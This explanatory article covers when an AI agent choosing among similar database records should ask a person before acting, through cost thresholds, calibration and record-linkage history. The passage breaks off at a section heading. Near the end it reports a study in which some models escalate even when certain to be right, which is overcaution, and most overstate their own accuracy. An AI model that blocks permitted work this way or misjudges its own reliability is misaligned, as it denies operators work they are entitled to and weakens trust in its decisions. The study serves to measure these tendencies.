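# When an AI agent must ask a person before acting on a record it has chosen

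## Record choices, costly mistakes and human approval

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It might send an email, change a booking or pay a bill. Many of these tasks involve a customer, a patient, a supplier or something else that already has a record in a database. The agent has to work out which record is the right one, and its selection is called its record choice. It can choose wrongly when several records look alike, so a company that uses agents has to decide which choices an agent may act on alone and which need a person's approval.

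Suppose an invoice arrives from "Northgate Supply". The agent searches the company's supplier file and finds three records: Northgate Supply Inc., Northgate Supply of Ohio Inc. and Northgate Supplies LLC, each with its own bank details. It gives the first a match probability of 0.97, meaning it estimates a 97% chance that this supplier sent the invoice. The other 0.03 covers the two remaining records and the possibility that the right one isn't in the list. Asking an employee to check costs $6. If the money goes to the wrong supplier, the company permanently loses 25% of it.

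Ordinary tests of agents can miss this kind of mistake because the agent does nearly everything right. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) distinguish choosing the right tool from choosing the right target. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly pick the email tool and then write to the wrong Alex. They tested five language models on 60 tasks with confusable targets. No run used the wrong tool, but agents that simply went ahead acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates don't show how often the mistake happens in everyday work.

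An agent can settle some of these choices by searching the records more thoroughly. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for company agents, two customer databases list different amounts for the same sales deal, but evidence already in the records shows which database the company relies on. In other cases, neither the instruction nor the records point to a single target, so any action is a guess. The Northgate invoice could be either kind of case, depending on whether it has a tax number printed on it, which might identify the right record, or only a name, which might not.

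### Where the candidate list comes from

The three Northgate records form a candidate list, which is the set of possible matches a system returns, usually ordered from most to least likely. Statisticians have built such lists since the 1950s in work called record linkage or entity resolution. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reviews the standard steps. The system first puts records into a common format. It then groups similar records into blocks, such as those that share a name code, and compares only records within the same block. This requires far fewer comparisons, but the system treats every record outside the block as a non-match without checking it.

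Within a block, the system compares records field by field and asks how telling the pattern of agreement is. Let m be the probability of seeing that pattern when two records truly match, u the probability of seeing it when they don't, and λ the share of compared pairs that are true matches. Bayes' rule then gives

match probability = 1 − 1 / (1 + (m/u) × λ/(1 − λ)).

If one supplier in a thousand is the right one, λ is 0.001, and the agreement has to be about 32,000 times as likely for a true match as for a false one before the probability of a match reaches 0.97. A shared bank account number might far exceed that ratio, while a shared name and postcode might fall far short of it.

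An agent's 0.97 may not come from any such calculation. Suresh Babu and Indukuri allow for scores from a language model, a retrieval model or a set of rules. Some scores only rank the candidates and don't measure how often the top one is right. The health-data standards body HL7 specifies a patient search that returns records from most to least likely, each with a score from 0 to 1. In a separate definition, HL7 adds a coded grade for how likely a match is, to supplement what it calls an "ordering" style score.

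The right record can also be missing from the list. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how often this happens with supplier records from United States federal contracts. The roster held 114,230 entities, which makes more than 6.5 billion possible pairs, so the candidates had to be narrowed first, a step called blocking. Gupta tried seven blocking methods, including ones that compare addresses or approximate meaning instead of spelling. For companies whose names share no distinctive word with their parent's, all seven together still left out 93.2% of the true links. That percentage shouldn't carry over to an ordinary supplier search, because linking subsidiaries to their owners is harder than finding two entries for the same firm. But an ordinary search can miss records in the same way. If Northgate has traded under a new name since a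 takeover and the supplier file still holds the old one, the search may never propose that record, and better ranking can't recover it.

Making the list of candidates longer helps only up to a point. HL7 warns that capping the number of results can exclude valid matches. But *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026), a paper on matching medical codes, predicts that a language model will match less accurately when given 100 candidates than when given 10 well-chosen ones, even when the longer list is more likely to contain the answer.

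### Wrong links, missed links and calibration

An agent can make two errors when choosing a record. In a wrong link, it chooses a record that belongs to someone or something else, as when it pays Northgate Supply of Ohio for work that Northgate Supply Inc. did. In a missed link, it fails to recognise the right record when it exists. It might then refuse to pay a genuine invoice, or create a second record for a supplier already on file, and a later invoice could go through twice. When the right record is missing from the candidate list, a missed link can lead to a wrong one, because the agent may choose the best of the wrong candidates.

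Early work on linking records already counted missed matches and wrong links separately. Binette and Steorts describe a 1959 project that linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The program missed about 1.7% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of the links it made were wrong. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter added a third outcome to "link" and "no link": the "possible link", which goes to a clerk. Their rule keeps both error rates below chosen limits while sending the clerk as few cases as possible. The idea that a machine should handle clear cases and a person doubtful ones is therefore much older than AI agents.

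How far a score of 0.97 can be trusted depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its choices are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) test this by checking, for example, that 50% to 60% of the pairs a model scores between 0.5 and 0.6 are real matches. They tested RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on six sets of records and found it slightly overconfident, with an average gap between stated and actual rates of roughly 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points.

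A gap of that size is harmless for many uses, but it matters a good deal near the top of the scale. If choices scored 0.97 are really right 94% of the time, the agent makes six wrong payments in every hundred instead of three, and anyone who budgeted for losses from the stated figure has budgeted for only half of them. An average can also hide much larger gaps in some bands of scores. On one set of product records, the average gap was about 2 points, but the gap in the worst band was 93. RoBERTa gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 1, so the bands in between probably held few cases, but a product that sends doubtful matches to a person depends on those bands.

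### What a mistake costs

The error cost is the loss, after any recovery, if the agent acts on a wrong record. In the supplier example, the company still owes the real Northgate the full amount, so it loses the part of the first payment it can't recover, which is $500 on a $2,000 invoice. A fuller account would add staff time and late fees. The review cost is the time, delay and interruption of asking a person, which is $6 in this example.

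How much can be recovered after a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long. On the American ACH network, a sender can reverse a payment to an incorrect receiver under the rules of Nacha, the network's governing body, but the reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. Even if the reversal arrives in time, the receiving bank has no obligation to process it and may return it if the account lacks the funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work* states that nobody can cancel a payment on Britain's Faster Payments system once it has been sent, though banks must follow a set procedure to help recover it. The British guidance service MoneyHelper tells customers that the bank will begin investigating within two working days, ask the other account holder to return the money and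 report the outcome within 20 working days.

A wrong payment becomes harder to recover as the days pass. Someone who spots it on the second day can ask for a reversal under the ACH rules, but by the end of the month they have to rely on the recipient's goodwill.

The decline can be faster with information than with money. In the High Court's judgment in *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), Mr Justice Edis traced how an examiner linked a court order to the wrong company in Britain's company register. In February 2009 the registrar's office received an order to wind up Taylor & Son Limited. The order had no company number, so the examiner, who had about 33 years' experience, searched by name. He saw at least two companies with very similar names and chose Taylor & Sons Limited, an unrelated engineering firm. He handled about 200 documents that day.

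The entry went onto the register on a Friday, and staff removed it the following Monday. By then the office had already sent the information to subscribers, including credit agencies, and removing the entry could not undo what people had read. The office issued its first correction to one of those data feeds on March 10, and two other feeds had no way to change an entry. Suppliers stopped giving the firm credit, and it went into administration on April 9. The judge found that the error had caused the firm's collapse. BBC News reported in *Companies House mistake 'caused firm's collapse'* that the former owner claimed £8.8 million, and later covered the confidential settlement in *Taylor & Sons 'spelling mistake' court battle settled*.

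Inside a company, a mistaken record also does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, because later work builds on it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an agent set up a customer in accounting software as an individual when the task called for a company. At step 311 of 398, the agent checked the balance, saw a label with the expected names and took the record for the right one. Every invoice and payment entry depended on that customer record, so all of them were invalid. The agent had created the wrong type of record rather than chosen the wrong one from a list, but a wrong choice would spread through the accounts in the same way.

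### Ways to involve a person

The strictest control is to prohibit the agent from taking a certain action, however high its match probability. For example, a company could forbid payment to any supplier that the agent has identified by name alone. The health-software company Medplum has a similar mode in its patient search, which releases a record only if exactly one candidate is a certain match. But a prohibition needs enforcing. The company register had a written policy from 2003 requiring examiners to reject winding-up orders that lacked a company number. The examiner in the Taylor & Sons case knew of the policy but thought it was a training document, and his section routinely ignored it.

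A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves an action before the agent takes it. The agent prepares the payment, then waits. It can do this every time, or it can work alone until a signal triggers escalation, which means handing the decision to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical signals: sensitive data, an operation that nobody can undo, or confidence below a threshold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible act is only notifying someone. The reviewer also needs to see the details of the action, since a person who is shown only the plan "pay the Northgate invoice" cannot notice that the bank details belong to Northgate of Ohio.

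Having a person check payments after the agent makes them causes no delay. It makes sense where the company can still undo the action by the time of the check. A daily check leaves time to reverse an ACH payment, but by the time of a monthly check, most payments are too old to reverse.

With sampling, a person inspects only a fraction of the agent's actions. A 5% random sample will on average miss 95% of the wrong payments, so it does little to protect any particular invoice. It is useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong, and therefore whether the records it chooses with a confidence of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using such performance data to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed, and setting the level of human involvement by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.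 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise favours requiring approval for each decision above a certain value and supervising decisions below it more lightly.

### Reaching a person and catching the mistake

An agent should ask a person before acting on its choice of record when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of asking. This cost boundary depends on prices and probabilities. Whether the person will notice a wrong choice is a separate question.

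A reviewer can see a wrong choice and still approve it. If an agent chooses records for 1,000 invoices like Northgate's, with well-calibrated scores of 0.97, about 30 of the choices will be wrong. Sending all 1,000 to a reviewer costs $6,000 and puts every mistake in front of a person. The catch rate is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer stops. At a catch rate of 100%, the company avoids every loss. At 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 12 wrong payments still go out with the reviewer's approval.

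In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report recounted by Fortune (2025). One employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. The error was in the amount rather than the choice of record, but it still passed a human approval step.

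*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, where someone only signs, from substantive review, where someone examines the evidence. A log of approvals looks the same in both cases, but a company can tell them apart by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, so a rule that sends more cases to a person may lower the share of errors caught across all of them.

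Even a reviewer with plenty of time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, a reviewer might see "97% match" and click "approve" without comparing the bank details. The same bias makes omissions dangerous. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that clinicians who rely on an AI system won't independently recover a finding that it left out. A supplier record missing from the candidate list could go unnoticed for the same reason.

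A position effect occurs when a candidate's place in a list changes how a reviewer judges it. This can happen without any trust in the machine, for example because people read from the top and stop at the first record that seems good enough. Automation bias can occur even when there is only one candidate. The two are hard to tell apart in a list ordered by match probability, because the top record is also the machine's recommendation. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter has to show reviewers the same records in a different order.

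## Deriving the cost boundary from expected losses

Suppose for now that the reviewer always identifies the right record. Asking then costs the review cost and nothing more. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent has chosen correctly and the full error cost if it hasn't. If p is the match probability of the agent's choice, acting alone loses (1 − p) × error cost on average, so the agent should ask when

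(1 − p) × error cost > review cost.

On the $2,000 Northgate invoice, a 3% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $15. Asking costs only $6, so the agent should ask. On a $400 invoice, the possible loss is $100 and the expected loss is $3, so the agent should pay without asking.

Dividing both sides by the error cost turns the rule into a threshold on probability. The agent should ask when

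p < 1 − review cost / error cost.

For the $2,000 invoice the threshold is 1 − 6/500, or 0.988, and a match probability of 0.97 falls short of it. Dividing by 1 − p instead gives a threshold on money:

error cost > review cost / (1 − p).

At 0.97, that is $6 / 0.03, or $200. The company loses a quarter of any payment sent to the wrong supplier, so a $200 loss corresponds to an $800 payment. The agent can pay invoices of up to $800 without asking and should ask about larger ones.

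An $800 payment limit in a policy is correct for only one match probability. At a probability of 0.99, the boundary is a payment of $2,400, with an error cost of $600.

| Match probability | Error cost at the boundary | Payment at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $60 | $240 |
| 0.95 | $120 | $480 |
| 0.97 | $200 | $800 |
| 0.99 | $600 | $2,400 |
| 0.999 | $6,000 | $24,000 |

The cost boundary triples when the match probability rises from 0.97 to 0.99, because the chance of a mistake falls from 3% to 1%. A flat rule such as "require approval for everything over $1,000" ignores match probability. Under that rule, the agent would pay a $900 invoice without review at a match probability of 0.90, where the expected loss is $22.50, but would send a $1,100 invoice to a reviewer at 0.999, where the expected loss is about 28 cents.

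Some costs don't grow with the payment. If tracing a misdirected payment also took $50 of staff time, the boundary at 0.97 would fall from $800 to $600, because $50 plus a quarter of $600 is $200, the same as a quarter of $800.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes the same comparison for a robot that has to diagnose its own failure before repairing it. A wrong diagnosis adds a cost of 10. If a question costs 1, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 59% if a question costs 3 and to 24% if it costs 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. These figures also allow for a person who sometimes gives a useless or wrong answer. The probability in the rule is the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that often misdiagnoses a fault should ask even if a better program might diagnose it easily. Likewise, the boundary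 for the three Northgates depends on how often this particular agent can tell them apart, even if an experienced clerk may find it easy.

### The reject option

Researchers in pattern recognition call this a reject option, which lets a system that sorts items into classes decline to classify a doubtful one. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for using it. If the loss from an error is 1 and the loss from a rejection is c, the system should accept the most probable class only when its probability is above 1 − c. For the $2,000 invoice, c is 6/500, which gives the 0.988 threshold again.

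A stricter threshold means fewer errors but more rejections. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If the match probabilities were right, a company could therefore work out how many wrong payments to expect by counting the cases its agent would escalate at each threshold.

In the simplest version of the rule, c is the same for every item. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c varies from case to case. c has to vary for payments because a $6 review is a quarter of the possible loss on a $96 invoice and about a thousandth of the possible loss on a $20,000 one.

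The rule also works without exact probabilities, as long as the system puts each item on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 will accept an item whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Tepping's magazine subscriptions

Two years before Chow's paper, Benjamin Tepping of the US Census Bureau published *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), which gave a rule for matching records that allowed more than two actions. He used the subscriber files of two large magazine publishers. When an order arrived, the publisher had to decide whether it came from someone already on file. Staff at one of the publishers estimated the cost of each of five actions, both if the order and the subscriber record belonged to the same person and if they didn't.

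| Action | Cost if the records match | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Link them | $0.00 | $6.01 |
| Link them for now and look for more information | $0.41 | $1.13 |
| Do nothing until there is more information | $0.77 | $0.77 |
| Keep them separate for now and look for more information | $0.82 | $0.41 |
| Keep them separate | $2.59 | $0.00 |

The expected loss of an action is the average of its two possible losses, weighted by the match probability P. For linking outright, it is 6.01 × (1 − P). For linking for now, it is 0.41 × P + 1.13 × (1 − P), which simplifies to 1.13 − 0.72P. The two are equal when P is 4.88/5.29, or about 0.92, so the publisher should link outright above that point. The same calculation gives a boundary of about 0.64 between linking for now and separating for now, and about 0.19 between separating for now and separating outright.

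The thresholds differ because a wrong link cost $6.01 and a missed link cost $2.59. The publisher therefore needed to be 92% sure before linking outright, but only 81% sure before keeping the records apart.

Waiting is never the best action. It costs 77 cents whatever the probability, while separating for now costs less than that whenever P is below 0.88, and linking for now costs less whenever P is above 0.50. The cheaper of these two provisional actions costs the most at P = 0.64, where both cost 67 cents. If the publisher had been unable to act provisionally, waiting would have been the best choice for P from 0.30 to 0.87.

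An agent that can only pay or stop is in that second position. An agent might also be able to schedule the Northgate payment for the next morning, ask a person in the meantime, and cancel if the answer is no. This option resembles Tepping's provisional link and may cost less than stopping, because the supplier is still paid on time if the agent chose the right record.

Tepping tested the rule on about 10,000 subscription orders. He compared each order only with subscribers who had the same post office and the same first four letters of the surname, which produced about 192,000 pairs. He sorted these into 52 classes by how their details agreed. At least two people judged whether each pair was a match, and he used the share of matches in each class as its match probability. The publisher's existing rule, which staff had designed by intuition, had an expected cost of about $1,800 on this sample.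 The cost-based rule reduced this to about $950.

The saving came partly from checking doubtful links and partly from no longer checking pairs that were very likely different. In one class of 56 pairs, only 46% were matches, but the old rule linked them all, at a cost of $180.30. Keeping them separate for now and checking them reduced the cost to $33.62. In a class of 161 pairs, only 8% were matches, but the old rule linked them provisionally and looked for more information, at a cost of $172.57. Keeping them separate without checking reduced the cost to $33.67, even though it missed 13 matches.

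The true saving was probably somewhat smaller than the measured one. Tepping chose the actions and measured the result on the same sample, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. He also planned a more thorough check of whether the judges were right about the matches, but never carried it out.

He suggested reducing the cost further by using extra details to split the most expensive classes. A split saves money only if the resulting groups call for different actions. Suppose an agent has many $2,000 invoices with a match probability of 0.97, all of which go to a reviewer at $6 each. The agent then compares bank account numbers and finds that 80% of its choices are 99.5% likely to be right, while the other 20% are only 87% likely. It can pay the safer group without asking, at an expected loss of $2.50 per invoice, and send the rest to a reviewer. The average cost falls from $6 to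 $3.20 an invoice. If the comparison had only separated choices at 0.96 from choices at 0.98, it would have saved nothing, because both groups fall below the 0.988 threshold and would still go to a reviewer.

### Fixing the error rates instead

In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), published a year after Tepping's paper, Fellegi and Sunter have the user set limits on two error rates instead of assigning a loss to each mistake. The two rates are the share of non-matching pairs that the system links and the share of matching pairs that it fails to link.

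Fellegi and Sunter's rule ranks every pattern of agreement by the ratio m/u, from the strongest evidence of a match to the weakest. The system links pairs from the top of the ranking until it has used up the permitted share of wrong links, and rejects pairs from the bottom until it has used up the permitted share of missed ones. A clerk reviews the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for clerks. They wanted to limit manual work because it was expensive, and they thought an automatic system that left a large share of cases to clerks was "of doubtful utility".

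Tepping's rule and Fellegi and Sunter's rule rank cases in the same order. Binette and Steorts explain that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss also means comparing m/u with thresholds. The two rules differ in where they set those thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter's proof doesn't depend on how common matches are, because each error rate is a share of either the matches or the non-matches. They note that how common matches are would matter if the aim were to minimise a general loss.

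In those error rates, a limit of 0.25% on wrong links means 0.25% of all non-matching pairs. If a company compares each invoice with 1,000 suppliers, 999 of the pairs are non-matching, and the limit allows about 2.5 wrong links per invoice. A product manager who wants at most one payment in 400 to go to the wrong supplier needs a limit on the share of chosen records that are wrong instead.

Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001), in *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, repeat two criticisms that they attribute to Tepping: Fellegi and Sunter's method leaves out the possibility that the two mistakes may have very different costs, and it leaves out both the cost of manual review and the chance that the reviewer is wrong. They extend the cost-based method to any number of actions and state its thresholds as values of m/u. With Tepping's prices, and with matches and non-matches equally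 common, the publisher should link a pair outright only if m/u is at least about 11.9. If only one pair in a thousand is a match, that threshold is 999 times as high, or about 11,900. Better evidence can save far more than a better threshold. In their simulation of a million pairs, half of them matches, the total cost fell from $222,700 when the system compared one field to $18,791 when it compared four.

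For payments, the cost-based method is usually better because the company can estimate what both mistakes would cost, and those costs vary widely from one invoice to the next. Fellegi and Sunter's rule would treat a $20 invoice and a $20,000 invoice alike if the supplier details agreed equally well, unless someone set separate error limits for them. Tepping similarly advises users of his method to put records in separate classes when a wrong link costs more for some than for others, and to find the best action for each class.

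Fixed error rates make more sense when nobody can put a credible price on a mistake, or when a contract or regulator has already set the rate. A hospital might accept one wrong patient record in 100,000 without agreeing on what that mistake costs in dollars. Census errors are also hard to price in advance, because thousands of later users will rely on the same linked file for different purposes. Winkler, in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011), reports that the matching system for the 1990 US census had a false-match rate of 0.2%, needed 200 clerks, and took three to six weeks. Earlier estimates for a mainly manual process were 3,000 people for six months, with a false-match rate of up to 5%.

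The drawback is that the amount of review can change without warning. During the census work, the number of cases sent to clerks rose sharply in three regions in one week. Two data-entry workers had found a way around the checks on year of birth, so the system couldn't compare ages for any of their records. A product with a fixed error limit would need spare reviewers for weeks like that.

Sometimes the number of reviewers limits how many cases can be checked. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Tadeusz Pietraszek's method, which minimizes total cost while keeping the share of cases on which the classifier abstains below a cap. If a payments team can check 50 invoices a day, the agent would send it the 50 with the largest expected losses. A $10,000 invoice at 0.99, with an expected loss of $25, would take priority over a $600 invoice at 0.90,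 with an expected loss of $15.

### Several candidates and "none of these"

All of these methods judge one pair of records at a time, but an agent with a candidate list must decide which record, if any, is the right one. Judging each pair separately can produce impossible answers, such as linking one invoice to two suppliers. Tepping suggested resolving such cases at a later stage.

Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, builds the restriction into the calculation. He considers two files in which each person appears at most once, and gives separate costs to four outcomes:

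- leaving the case for review
- deciding that no record matches when one does
- linking to a record when no record matches
- linking to the wrong record when the right one is also on file

Linking an invoice to the wrong supplier when the right supplier has a record can cost more than linking it when no record matches. The company then has two accounts to correct, because the wrong supplier's record has an extra invoice and the right supplier's record is missing one.

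Write L for the cost of linking when no record matches, and L + E for the cost of choosing the wrong record when the right one is on file. The expected loss from choosing a candidate is then

L × P(no record matches) + (L + E) × P(another record matches).

The agent should choose the candidate when this is less than the review cost. Rearranged as a threshold on the candidate's own match probability p, the condition is

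p > 1 − review cost / L + (E / L) × P(another record matches).

Without the last term, this is the original rule. The last term raises the threshold when much of the remaining probability belongs to other records on file.

A $600 Northgate invoice has a match probability of 0.97. A wrong payment loses $150, so the original rule gives an expected loss of $4.50 and the agent should pay. If untangling the two accounts costs another $100 when the right supplier is also on file, the expected loss depends on how the remaining 3% is split. With 2% for the other two Northgates and 1% for "none of these", the expected loss is 2% of $250 plus 1% of $150, or $6.50, and the agent should ask. With 0.5% and 2.5%, it is $5.00 and the agent should pay. The top score is 0.97 in both cases, so a product that keeps only that score can't distinguish them.

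The agent needs a separate threshold for answering "none of these." If it wrongly concludes that an invoice comes from a new supplier, it creates a duplicate record. Suppose a duplicate costs $60 to fix and a review costs $6. The agent should then create a new record without asking only if it is more than 90% sure that no existing record matches.

Sadinle's thresholds apply when each kind of mistake costs at least twice as much as a review. Under that condition, the agent never links to a record that is less than 50% likely to be right, so it never assigns one record to two people. For payments so small that a mistake costs less than $12, the agent can still compare the expected costs directly, but it may need a further step to prevent conflicting assignments.

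A small example in the paper shows why it is so useful to have a person review a list of possible matches. A record for "John Doe", born in 1990, could match John M. Doe, John H. Doe or John G. Doe, all born that year. If the three are equally likely, none can reach a 50% probability of being the right one. Suppose a system assigns a loss of 1 to missing a link, 1 to linking when no match exists, and 2 to linking to the wrong record when the right one is on file. Even if John Doe is almost certainly on file, picking one of the three has an expected loss of about 1.33, while declaring no match has an expected loss of about 1, so the system will declare no match. Another common method would pick one of the three arbitrarily. A person with access to more information might quickly identify the right record.

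Sadinle then applied the method to two lists of civilians killed in El Salvador's civil war, with 4,420 and 1,324 records. He again weighted the three mistakes 1, 1 and 2, and a review 0.1. The system linked 136 of the 1,324 records, found no match for 1,019 and left 169 for review. Many of those 169 had more than one plausible match, like John Doe. When Sadinle required a decision on every record, the system linked 51 of the 169 and declared the other 118 unmatched. Nobody knows how many of those decisions were wrong, because the true matches between these lists have not been verified.

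*CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar rule to a robot that can carry out a command, ask about it or refuse it. In the paper's example, the chance that a command is clear has a weight of 1 in favour of acting, while the chance that it is unsafe has a weight of 18 against and the chance that it is ambiguous has a weight of 5 against. If a command can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should stop acting alone once the chance that it is unsafe reaches about 5%. If it can only be clear or ambiguous, the threshold is about 17%. As with the Northgate candidates, the decision depends on what might be wrong as well as on how likely the robot is to be right.

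### What a question costs

The $6 review cost is also a simplification. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the cost of asking into the interruption when a question arrives, the time needed to answer it and the delay while the task waits. The delay depends on how many other agents are waiting for the same person. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent's question separately can always be optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. A company with one agent and an idle reviewer can use a fixed $6, but one with 20 agents and a single busy reviewer should expect the review cost to rise during the day, and the boundary should rise with it.

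An agent can also look for the answer itself before asking. Wang and colleagues show how the value of searching falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Northgate's tax number is in the company's files, and that each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the number is there, so the second search has a 17% chance and the third about 8%. If a successful search saves a $6 review, the first is worth $1.80, the second about $1.03 and the third just under 50 cents. If each search costs 50 cents, the agent should search at most twice before asking.

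The agent doesn't always have to finish searching before it asks. Wang and colleagues find that if the agent has other work to do on the task, it can be better to ask early and carry on while waiting for a reply. The agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself.

### Guessed costs and wrong probabilities

Companies rarely know their error costs precisely. Tepping thought that even "rough guesses" were extremely useful, and the Northgate figures support this. Suppose the company assumes it loses 25% of a misdirected payment, but really loses 50%. The correct boundary at 0.97 is then $400 rather than $800, so the agent pays invoices between those amounts without asking when it should ask. It still handles all other invoices correctly. The bad guess costs the company at most $6 an invoice, because even just under $800 the expected loss is about $12 and a review would have cost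 $6. If the true loss is only 12.5%, the agent asks unnecessarily about invoices between $800 and $1,600, and wastes at most $3 on each.

A moderate error in the boundary does limited damage because it affects only cases where asking and acting have similar expected losses. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can do more damage. A company might make a mistake that large if it counts only the lost money and forgets that a wrong payment could reveal a confidential contract.

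Errors in the match probability have the same effect, since the rule multiplies the chance of a mistake by its cost. If choices scored at 0.97 are right only 94% of the time, the correct boundary is again $400. When the probability is close to 1, even a small error in it can greatly change the chance of a mistake. An agent that reports 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 is wrong ten times as often as it reports. It will pay invoices of up to $24,000 without asking, when it should ask about anything over $2,400. On a $24,000 invoice, the company takes an expected loss of $60 to save a $6 review. Language models often overstate their confidence, so the reported probability is more likely to be too high than too low.

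*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, which they usually aren't. It cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. Such estimates can be very wrong, as Sadinle found when he also analysed his two lists of war records with a standard version of Fellegi and Sunter's method, which has to estimate from the data how often matching records agree on each detail. The standard method's estimate was that true matches had the same given name only 1.5% of the time, while the estimate from Sadinle's own model was a far more believable 69%. The standard method linked 756 records, although by his model's estimate the lists had only 216 to 274 people in common.

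Fumera and colleagues proposed using several thresholds, one for each class of item. A payments product could similarly set one threshold for choices based on a tax number and another for choices based on a name. Instead of trusting the formula and the agent's scores, it could also pick the thresholds that would have led to the lowest losses in past cases with known outcomes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that a method of this kind has done better than Chow's rule on real data.

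With either approach, the company has to find out how often its agent is wrong. Winkler observes that very few matching projects estimate their error rates. He also found that the best settings for the census differed between neighbouring areas, such as a city and its suburbs, so a rate measured on one set of suppliers may not hold for another.

Measuring the agent's error rate is impractical for very large payments. A mistake on a $100,000 invoice costs $25,000, so the agent should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below 6/25,000, or about 1 in 4,200. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company would have to check about 12,500 similar choices and find no mistakes. Few companies make that many payments of that size, so it is simpler to spend the $6 to ask a person every time.

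## Tests of whether agents escalate at the right point

A company can calculate the cost boundary and build it into the software around the agent, or it can let the agent decide when to ask. An agent that decides for itself has to judge how likely it is to be right, then weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a question. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested both skills in eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

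The models had to predict decisions real people had made: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save, was a secondary check.

Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model being tested received a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model being tested then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person.

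The hints varied widely in accuracy, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which it crossed a 50% escalation rate. This is the model's implicit threshold, below which it usually escalates rather than acts.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which that threshold is right |
|---|---|---|
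| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The last column follows from the threshold formula, 1 − review cost / error cost. Nobody told the models what a mistake would cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake cost about twice as much as a question, while a mistake on the $2,000 Northgate invoice costs 83 times as much. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would usually ask even when it was certain to be right.

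Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was 38 points less cautious than its smaller counterpart. A company that upgrades its model could therefore change its threshold substantially without meaning to. These figures are rough, though, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, which a straight line doesn't capture.

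To measure the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints that stated it. If a model then escalated 30% of the time, they took its estimate to be the stated accuracy that had produced the same 30% rate. The estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. If removing it also makes the model escalate more readily for other reasons, the method will understate that estimate.

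### Telling a model what a mistake costs

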